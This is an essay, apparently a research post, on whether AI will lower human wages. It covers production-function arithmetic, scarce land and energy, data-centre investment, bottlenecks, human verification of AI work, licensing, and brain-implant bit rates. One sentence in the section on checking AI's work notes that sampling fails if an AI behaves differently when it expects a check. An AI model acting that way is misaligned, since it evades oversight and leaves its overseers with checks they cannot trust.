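Because a is less than one, the wage falls as L rises, unless K or A rises too. If labour and capital grow by the same factor, the wage is multiplied by that factor raised to the power a + b − 1. The table shows what happens when different inputs grow 1,000-fold while technology stays the same. In the rows where a + b = 1, a is two-thirds and b is one-third.

| What grows 1,000-fold | a + b | Effect on the wage |
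|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 1 | Falls by 90% |
| Labour and capital | 1 | No change |
| Labour and capital | 0.9 | Halves |
| Capital only | 1 | Rises tenfold |

Wages could fall sharply at first if AI workers multiply faster than factories and railways. If a + b = 1, meaning constant returns to scale, wages would recover as investors built more capital. Barnett's intuition for constant returns is that an identical second Earth would double the world's output. But the Earth can't be duplicated, and if production also needs land or energy in fixed supply, a + b is less than one. If a + b is 0.9 and both labour and capital grow 1000-fold, wages are multiplied by 1000⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.5, so they halve.

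The last row shows how much the effect on wages depends on counting AI as labour. If AI is a tool that still needs people to use it, it belongs in K, and the same 1,000-fold increase raises wages tenfold. Past machines have mostly been tools of this kind.

Better technology could also make up for a fixed supply of land. With a + b = 0.9, technology only has to double to cancel the effect on wages of a 1,000-fold increase in labour and capital. Barnett thinks progress could outweigh scarcity for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

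In a farming society, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because when they fell that low, workers starved and the labor of those who survived became more valuable. AI workers would remove this floor, because their number wouldn't shrink when people went hungry. Competition could then push wages down to the cost of running an AI, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses that don't follow from the equation. An argument about what happens over 30,000 years gives little reason to expect a collapse by 2045, so the 20-year estimate depends mainly on AI multiplying faster than other capital. Barnett also expects laws, a preference for human service and distrust of AI to protect some jobs for a while. His estimates cover only wages, and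 he is fairly optimistic that people could live well on investments, welfare payments or charity.

### Could workers simply do without AI?

Restrepo's proof that total wages can't end up below their pre-AI level rests on a thought experiment. Suppose workers averaged $100 a day before AI and average only $80 afterwards. A small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way. They would make $100 each, and the rest of the economy would lose only the $80 each had been adding, so total output would rise by $20 for each person in the zone. But in competitive markets, any rearrangement that raises output should already have happened, so average pay can't stay at $80.

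The argument implies that workers as a group would not lose income, but individual workers still could. A programmer could lose most of her income while a nurse gained more than the programmer lost. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs scarce resources other than compute and human skill, because a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AI economy to buy land and energy.

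Barnett's equation shows how large a difference this can make. Suppose labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1, and output before AI is 100. Workers earn 60, owners of capital 30 and landowners 10. If labour and capital grow 1,000-fold, output grows about 500-fold:

Income of human workers: 60 × 0.5 = 30

Income of landowners: 10 × 501 = 5,010

Restrepo notes that total income from everything except compute can't fall, even when other resources are scarce. In this example, wages and land rents together rise from 70 to 5,040. He observes that people own land as well as their labour, but land is owned much less equally. Someone with no land earns half as much as before, while rents are 500 times higher, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land. Food and housing, which need land, could become unaffordable even as most other goods stayed affordable.

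### Competing with AI for land and energy

Smith also considers this the main danger. Unlike compute, energy meets people's basic needs, and AI's owners might bid up its price until others couldn't afford fuel or food. He gives two precedents for markets directing a local resource to richer buyers far away. Farming companies use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing crops for sale is also thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

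Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, either by limiting AI's use of resources or by taxing its owners. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain. He now favours laws to keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need, though perhaps not a hard cap.

Such limits would protect wages only if AI was taking something people needed. In Restrepo's model, where compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, restricting compute can hold wages down. In the two-task economy, for example, workers earn 0.5 with 100 units of compute and 1 with 400. At present AI is a large new source of demand for electricity, but it is far from using most of the supply. In Dean's forecast, US data centres for AI would use about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity by the end of 2027.

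Smith thinks something other than energy may continue to limit compute. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. He concludes that the main bottlenecks are specific to compute and don't take resources that people need. But building a chip factory takes money, materials and engineers that could have gone into homes or hospitals, so people and AI already compete for investment.

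### Krugman on investment that employs hardly anyone

Paul Krugman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, thinks this competition is already hurting workers. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (October 2026), he cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a typical 200-megawatt data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs between 50 and 150 people. In the rest of the US economy there is about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker:

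$8.2 billion ÷ $700,000 = about 11,700 workers

A data centre therefore employs about 1% as many people as the same investment would elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries.

He doesn't expect ten million more people to be unemployed. Workers who would have had those jobs will look for others, which will push wages down. For example, in Barnett's equation, if capital has an exponent of one-third and people outside the AI industry have 10% less of it to work with, their wages fall by about 3.5%, even if AI never learns to do anyone's job.

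The argument works only if data centres replace other investment instead of adding to it. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman shows that US investment in information technology and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen. He thinks borrowing for AI has raised interest rates, which discourages builders of homes and factories more than buyers of chips that will be obsolete in a few years. Data centres have also made electricity and memory chips scarcer for other industries. Other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s because a lot of money came in from abroad, but Krugman sees no such inflow now.

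The timing fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since other things could have raised interest rates or discouraged construction. The effect might also be temporary. If AI makes the economy much more productive, there will be more income to invest in everything else.

Krugman says he is following David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. He recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (June 2026) that Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but changed his mind by the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821. Ricardo now argued, Krugman (2025) explains, that machines could make society richer while reducing employment and leaving workers worse off. Krugman too doubted at first, in June 2026, that AI would do much harm to labour, but by October the scale of the spending had made him more pessimistic.

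His figures also cast doubt on whether displaced workers could all find jobs producing AI. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), as in Zhu's paper, the price of AI sets the pay of workers it can replace, and once AI is cheaper than they are, they all move into producing it. Construction and chip manufacturing do provide jobs, but the AI industry would have to employ far more people than today's data centres do to absorb everyone AI displaced.

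### Why comparative advantage didn't save horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966. By then the number of horses in the US had fallen by about 85% from its peak. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why comparative advantage hadn't protected the horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of transport and the tractor gives up 10. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and having it plough one acre frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles.

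If those 10 ton-miles earn the farmer $1 and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Feed became cheaper as tractors spread, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, so the savings on feed weren't enough to make them worth keeping.

For a long time, new transport technology didn't reduce the demand for horses. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but people shipped far more goods. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but the extra passengers and freight needed local transport, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in almost every job. Tabarrok's two centuries of stable labour shares could likewise be a good guide to the effects of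 AI that does only some jobs, but a poor guide to those of AI that does them all.

Tabarrok thinks people differ from horses in three ways. He argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, so there was no task at which horses were relatively strong. People can also use new technology to become more productive, while horses couldn't drive tractors. Finally, people own the machines and can spend the proceeds on things other people make. These differences are real, although the last helps only if the owners want human services.

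Being able to use technology helps people only if investors think they are worth equipping. A comment by the horse essay's author describes a simple economy where capital can either equip workers or build robots that need no workers. If capital earns a third of the income in the human part of the economy, wages fall unless technology for workers improves at least a third as fast as technology for robots. Suppose robots improve by 10% a year and workers' tools by 1.5%. Investors gradually move their money into robots, leaving each worker with less equipment. Even though workers' tools keep improving, wages fall by almost 3% a year, halving in about 25 years.

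### Disputes about facts and about assumptions

Tabarrok expects automation to give each worker more capital, but Krugman claims that AI investment is replacing other investment and expects AI to leave workers with less capital. They also disagree about the labour share, which Krugman says was falling rapidly even before AI. Tabarrok says it has hardly changed once employers' spending on healthcare and pensions is counted as pay. Better data could settle both disagreements.

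Employment data don't yet support either side. Esposito and Zhang examined job gains and losses at US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no relation between these and an industry's exposure to language models. Their model predicts this if companies adopt AI slowly, but the result would be the same if AI had no effect on jobs. In the model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent before recovering.

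About 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940, according to research by Autor and colleagues that Esposito and Zhang cite. This disproves the idea that the amount of work is fixed, but it can't show who would do the new jobs if AI could learn them as quickly as people.

Barnett and Tabarrok disagree mostly about whether AI will be able to replace people in every task. Barnett defines AGI as able to do so, even in tasks invented later, while Tabarrok expects people to keep some strengths that AI lacks. The economist Brian Albrecht writes in *You are not a horse* that arguments like Barnett's depend entirely on the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. He is right that the conclusion follows almost automatically from that assumption, but tests of today's AI can't show whether the assumption will hold for AI in 2045.

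Barnett and Restrepo disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that wages hold up if labour and things people can build are the only scarce inputs, and that wages can fall if land or energy is also scarce. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, while Barnett expects growth to reach physical limits eventually. Today's economy provides little evidence about how scarce land and energy would be if there were a thousand times as many workers.

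## Which limits on work would more compute not remove?

Other things besides land and energy could stay scarce as the number of chips grows. Some work is physical, and some has steps that must happen in a fixed order. Some needs a person to check it or take responsibility for it, and some is worth buying only because a person does it. Any of these kinds of work could limit output and keep people employed, provided the rest of the economy can't do without it.

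### How one slow step holds back the rest

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do nine of them. Even if AI does its part instantly, the job still takes an hour, so no amount of compute can make it more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes n times faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

An economy has more room for manoeuvre than a single job, because people can buy more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. For two kinds of work, X₁ and X₂, with weights a₁ and a₂, output is:

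Y = (a₁ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is one-half, this simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂), which is Amdahl's law again. If both kinds of work have a weight of one-half and start at 1, output starts at 1 too. Ten times as much of the first kind raises output to 1.8, a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and an infinite amount raises it to 2. Output has a ceiling like this whenever the elasticity is below one. The two-task economy used earlier to illustrate Restrepo's model had an elasticity of exactly one, so its output kept growing even if only people did the second task.

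The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how high the ceiling is if machines become infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and nothing else changes. If that work now accounts for a share s of GDP:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Work done with infinite productivity | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
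|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, the average in one large survey of estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour. Recent studies put that figure between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. A low elasticity would produce this pattern and fits Shulman's low estimate of the historical return on extra compute.

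The 19% gain from automating all cognitive work looks implausibly small, partly because the formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they could do the remaining work as productively as the people and machines already doing it, the amount of that work done would rise by half, and output would rise by about 78%. On the same assumption, the 3.6 in the bottom row becomes 72. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, so the actual gain would probably lie between the two estimates for a long time.

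When Jones and Tonetti let automation spread from task to task in their model, the outcome depends on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the pace of US business as a whole since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is possible only because the model has no other limits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

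Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because fixing those would be most profitable. This is a good reason to expect a faster transition than in the 13% case, but aiming research at a bottleneck doesn't help if research can't fix it.

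In some cases, compute itself is the limiting input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same kind of formula to AI research, with an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up AI software progress by at most about 30 times, because they would still need chips for their experiments. More chips would raise that ceiling but would do much less to relieve a shortage of manual labor.

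### Physical work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines do well at many things people find hard, such as algebra, and badly at things people find easy, such as picking up a cup. The usual explanation is that evolution refined human movement and vision over millions of years but did not select for skill at algebra.

Bara adds the paradox to Restrepo's model by assuming that language models need 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP/s for reasoning, while robots need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for tasks such as handling objects. If physical and cognitive work count equally and no amount of compute can automate the physical work, workers keep half of all income, as in the two-task economy where AI could never do the second task.

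With a lower elasticity, workers would do even better. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people always do the last 3% of tasks, and the share of income going to capital eventually falls to zero because what machines make becomes so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing compared with the work only people can do. As in Korinek and Suh's model, a few tasks could support everyone's wages, as long as AI never learned to do them.

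It is a strong assumption that some physical tasks can never be automated. Bara gets a permanent labour share only if some physical task would take infinite compute, or if compute stops growing. But a nurse can lift and wash a patient with a brain that runs on 20 watts, which suggests that these tasks need only finite compute. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough for anything a brain does, a thousand times less than the top of Bara's range.

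If the requirement is finite, it only causes a delay. Bara's own example puts the delay at 92 years, but this appears to come from a mix-up of units. The world's chips could do about 10²² FLOP each second in 2025, and Bara uses that number as their total for a year. The correct total is about 3 × 10²⁹, already a third of what his half a million manual workers would require. For a more realistic case, take a billion manual workers at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each:

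10²⁷ ÷ 10²² = 100,000 times the compute of 2025

At 3.3 times a year, compute would grow that much in less than ten years.

Manual workers therefore can't rely on a shortage of chips to protect their jobs for long, though a shortage of capable robots protects them better. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need, but factories still have to build it. A data centre that could control a billion robots is no use to a construction firm until those robots exist.

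The price of robots alone probably wouldn't protect many workers in rich countries. A robot that cost $50,000 and lasted for 15,000 hours of work, about three years at 100 hours a week, would cost $3.33 an hour. If it were a third as fast as a person, an hour's worth of human work would cost $10, plus electricity, repairs and the cost of its mistakes. Many employers would pay that for a robot that could do the whole job, so the main obstacle is the robots' skill.

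AI may also help robots learn skills faster. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote control programs for real robots. Each agent had its own robot, tested its own ideas and copied successful methods from the others, without human help. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly cut the time needed to find a program with a high success rate. But every extra agent needed another robot, and a trial can't run faster than the robot arm can move. The method also relies on resetting each trial and judging its success automatically, which is much easier on a laboratory bench than in a home bathroom.

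Jones and Tonetti think people are likely to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Every day is different in this kind of work, and a mistake can injure someone. Warehouses and factories should be easier to automate because people can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot.

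This limit protects many jobs. When Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of automating all cognitive work, they assume that it accounts for half of all labour income, which leaves half for other work. These other jobs could easily last years longer than office jobs, though displaced office workers would compete for them and hold down the pay. The protection is unlikely to be permanent, because AI can speed up the work of designing and building better robots.

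### Dividing work among many agents

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many chairs. Research is different, because discovering the same thing twice is worth little more than discovering it once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

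Most growth models don't limit how much research can be done in parallel. Trammell adds a limit by assuming that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. Examples of this technology include a simulator that lets engineers test a hundred changes at once and software for coordinating teams of agents. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the limit makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates with a delay. If it improves more slowly still, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

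Trammell notes that this limit has barely been studied, but experiments with teams of agents give some idea of it. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the work themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent. The agents overwrote one another's files, started on parts before the necessary groundwork existed, and spent whole rounds sending messages without finishing anything. Amdahl's law set an upper bound on the gains. Jobs in which most parts depended on earlier ones hardly got faster, while using almost six times as many tokens.

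Much larger teams of agents can work if they have better tools. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a team at Microsoft Research gave agents a shared workspace, a messaging system and a common record of findings, then asked them to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours. On five very hard programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19.3% to 28.8%. That is 49% more for 128 times as many agents, an elasticity of about 0.08. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so the last 896 agents added about four percentage points. Larger teams were also faster on pandoc, where 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while eight agents took an hour and a half.

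A hundred agents may do better as several small teams than as one big team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tasks where a program could score every attempt, such as speeding up GPU code or writing formal proofs. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result counted, beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30%.

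A simple formula explains the advantage of separate teams. If the scores of N independent attempts follow a bell curve, the best of them will be roughly:

best score = average + spread × √(2 × ln N)

Working together raises the average result, and having several teams gives more chances of an unusually good one. But the gain from more attempts soon levels off. Going from 100 attempts to a million moves the expected best result only from about three times the spread above the average to about five.

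AI agents may get better than people at working together. Trammell points out that new copies can start with everything the existing ones know and won't leave to found a competitor. But copies of one model currently tend to think alike, which can be a weakness. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

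The difficulty of dividing work among more agents protects very few jobs, however long it lasts. Human teams have the same problem, and usually a worse one, so a company that can't use another thousand agents on a project has no reason to hire a thousand people instead. It also doesn't affect work that comes in separate pieces, such as insurance claims. It mainly slows research and other large projects, and so it also slows the growth from automated science predicted in the most dramatic forecasts.

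### Checking the work and answering for it

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first keeps falling as compute gets cheaper, but the second depends on human time and experience, which can't be scaled up in the same way. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. According to the paper, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check the results in seconds.

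A rough calculation shows how much labour checking could absorb. Li and Bye estimated that frontier agents could supply as many working hours by the end of 2027 as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If a person spent six minutes checking each of those hours, the agents would need:

(140 to 700 million) × 0.1 = 14 to 70 million full-time checkers

Ten times as many AI agents would need ten times as many people to check their work, so output would grow only as fast as the number of qualified checkers, and extra chips would sit idle.

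There are three ways around this limit, and the only clearly bad one is for companies to skip the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that competition will push them towards this, because a company that deploys unchecked agents keeps the profits while others share the damage. The limit would then protect neither jobs nor customers.

Software could also do the checking. Wang and colleagues' agents could make hundreds of attempts at a proof because a program scored each one. Where no such program exists, another AI model can judge the work, but models may miss the same errors, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient.

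The third way is to check a sample. If 1% or more of the AI's jobs contained errors, a person who examined 300 at random would have at most about a 5% chance of finding none. That holds whether the AI has done ten thousand jobs or ten billion, so the sample need not grow with output. This works for routine work where an occasional error is tolerable. But to show with the same confidence that disasters happen less than once in a million jobs, someone would have to check about three million. Sampling also fails if the work changes, or if an AI behaves differently when it expects a check.

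More compute would not remove the need for someone to be answerable for the work. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis wants someone to sue, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts good incomes for those who can insure or guarantee what AI produces. But guaranteeing work depends more on capital than on labour. An insurer can cover a million diagnoses without reading any of them, if it knows how often they are wrong. Responsibility will probably provide high pay for a small number of experts and returns on a lot of capital.

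The supply of people who can check AI's work may shrink as demand for them grows. People learn to spot a bad contract by drafting many contracts as juniors, and companies that give the drafting to AI hire fewer juniors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". It also argues that senior experts undermine their own position when they record what they know, because the records become training data. Both effects would make today's experts more valuable for a while and leave fewer people to replace them.

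Checking could thus employ tens of millions of people while AI is useful but too unreliable to go unchecked. That seems unlikely to last in routine work, because every improvement in reliability reduces the checking needed. If the time spent checking each hour of an agent's work fell from six minutes to 36 seconds, the same number of agents would need a tenth as many checkers. Checking jobs should last longest where errors are rare, catastrophic and slow to be discovered, as in the design of a bridge or a drug, but far fewer people do that kind of work.

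### Work that people want from people

Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, and in medicine this is convincing. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor, and few would. People see a doctor mainly to get well, so patients who prefer a human doctor may stop insisting on one when the difference in results or price becomes large.

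The answer is much weaker where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Chess programs have beaten the world's best players for decades, yet people still watch humans play each other. A stronger program isn't a better substitute, because spectators want to see what a person can do. The same is true of a live concert or a friend's speech at a wedding. Restrepo partly accepts this. He lists hospitality, live performance and entertainment among the work that people might keep doing, but he expects this work to be supplementary, with its pay capped by the cost of compute.

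Whether Restrepo is right about pay depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. If they always spent a tenth of their income on services that only a person could provide, workers would keep at least a tenth of all income, however many chips there were. That compares with 4% in the two-task economy with 10,000 units of compute. If people instead spent a fixed sum on such services, workers' share would fall towards zero, as he predicts.

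The preference for human workers could last as long as people do, since it doesn't depend on AI being unable to do the work. But it probably protects fewer jobs than it seems to. Most hotel guests want a clean room at a good price, and many would accept a machine at the front desk. Audiences also concentrate on a few stars, so a large market for human performance may not employ many performers. Care work could be an important exception, because it takes many hours and the carer's company is often part of the service.

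### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Extra chips don't change who may sentence a defendant or vote on a bill. A country can reserve those powers for people for as long as its citizens want, even if AI would make better decisions. This protection may last longer than any other, but judges and legislators are a tiny part of any workforce.

Licensing rules in fields such as medicine and law cover many more people, but they protect jobs less well, because a rule can require a person's approval without requiring much of that person's time. Suppose a doctor has to sign every prescription. A doctor who spends 15 minutes with each patient can sign 32 in an eight-hour day, while one who spends 30 seconds reading an AI's recommendation can sign 960. The law would still reserve the task for doctors, but the country would need only a thirtieth as many to do it.

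*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forecast that regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but that automated AI researchers would then solve "all the remaining bottlenecks". Automated researchers might remove the technical obstacles, but they cannot repeal a licensing law. They could only make the law more expensive to keep, by widening the gap between the price of the protected service and the price of an AI alternative.

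How long voters would accept rules that reserve work for people probably depends on whom the rules hurt. Patients who wait weeks for an appointment have reason to demand that the rules change, while professionals whose incomes depend on the rules have reason to resist. Such rules are also harder to enforce when customers can get the service from abroad. A government can require human judges in its own courts, but it can't easily stop people from asking a foreign AI for legal advice.

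## Could people keep up by enhancing themselves, working with AI or owning compute?

Laws can reserve work for people, but they don't make people better at it. People could instead try to raise their own capacity, or share in AI's by working with it or owning the chips it runs on.

### What fixes a person's capacity

A data centre can add more racks, but a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. It also can't simply run faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a nerve fibre's volume and energy use rise with the square of the rate at which it transmits, and communication between neurons in the human cortex already takes 35 times as much energy as computation. A larger brain would also have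 longer connections and therefore longer delays. Jiang explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that evolution may have compensated for these delays with a small number of thick, fast fibres.

Nobody can copy a trained brain the way a company copies a trained model. Jiang argues that electrodes probably couldn't write a skill into someone else's brain. A pianist's brain activity, for example, suits her own hands, muscles and ways of correcting mistakes, so it would not suit another person's body. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could transfer purely factual knowledge.

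### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure a task in bits, Zheng and Meister count how many different outcomes a person could have chosen between in the time available, and ignore differences that don't matter, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. For an expert typist:

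2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character of English carries only about one bit of information because readers can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at roughly 12 bits a second, without having to move much. The rate is about 5 bits a second for memorising a long string of binary digits, 10 for playing the video game StarCraft professionally and 18 for memorising a pack of cards. Reading and recognising objects are the fastest of these tasks,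 at about 30 to 50 bits a second.

The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister can't explain why the remaining stream is so narrow, or why people follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A company can run a hundred agents to pursue a hundred lines of analysis at once, while a person has to work through them in turn.

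### What critics say about the figure

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Catching yourself after a stumble, for example, takes a lot of fast processing that you never consciously direct. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The objection therefore applies more to physical work such as plumbing than to desk work such as accounting.

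Other measurements suggest that 10 bits a second is only a rough average. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates only 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental control needed to choose between competing signals. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) reports that people process more information when a tracking task gets harder. Estimates also depend on the method of counting. Zheng and Meister list 13 bits a second for listening to English but 39 for speech across 17 languages, probably because the two figures account differently for how predictable language is.

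Work done at a low bit rate can still be hard and valuable. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves takes 5 bits whether the player is a beginner or a world champion, and a correct diagnosis may be the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Employers pay for good choices, which can take a lot of computation to find.

The limit matters most when people have to instruct AI or check its work. At one bit per character, an agent writing 900 words a minute produces 75 bits a second. Someone reading at 45 bits a second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, couldn't keep up with even one such agent.

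### Would a brain implant help?

A brain–computer interface records brain activity, and software translates it into text or cursor movements. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, is to let people keep up with AI through a high-bandwidth connection, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through such an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well.

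Results so far fit that prediction. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough test of everyday use. A man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. The often-quoted accuracy of over 99% comes from a test in which he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached 50 a minute with 96.5% accuracy.

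In October 2026 Neuralink reported 75 words a minute with 5.8% of words wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The result came from one participant in the first week of use, and the company didn't say what kind of test it used. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, gives a record of 78 words a minute for an earlier system limited to 1,024 words. The table converts these speeds at one bit per character and doesn't adjust for errors.

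| Way of producing words | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Card's participant, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink participant, October 2026 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Record with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |

Speed and accuracy scores can mislead when systems have vocabularies of different sizes. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) imagine a user who might want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. A system that recognises 50 of them perfectly conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that recognises all 1,000 but is right half the time conveys 3.98. By that reasoning, Neuralink's 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 is probably a better result than the record of 78.

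Cursor control has come closer to ordinary performance. People without paralysis use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and several Neuralink users have exceeded that. Neuralink has since reported 11.32 bits a second (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, 2026). Paradromics, a competitor, advertises more than 200 bits a second, but that figure measures how much information its device can carry, not how fast a person can communicate. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first trial participant had used the implant for speech in real time.

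More electrodes may not raise these rates much further. Jiang distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the brain states software can recognise in them, and the messages a person has decided to send. An implant might detect a word someone has considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose and confirm what to send. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit on conscious thought. Jiang is less certain, because nobody has measured whether people form ideas faster than their bodies can express them.

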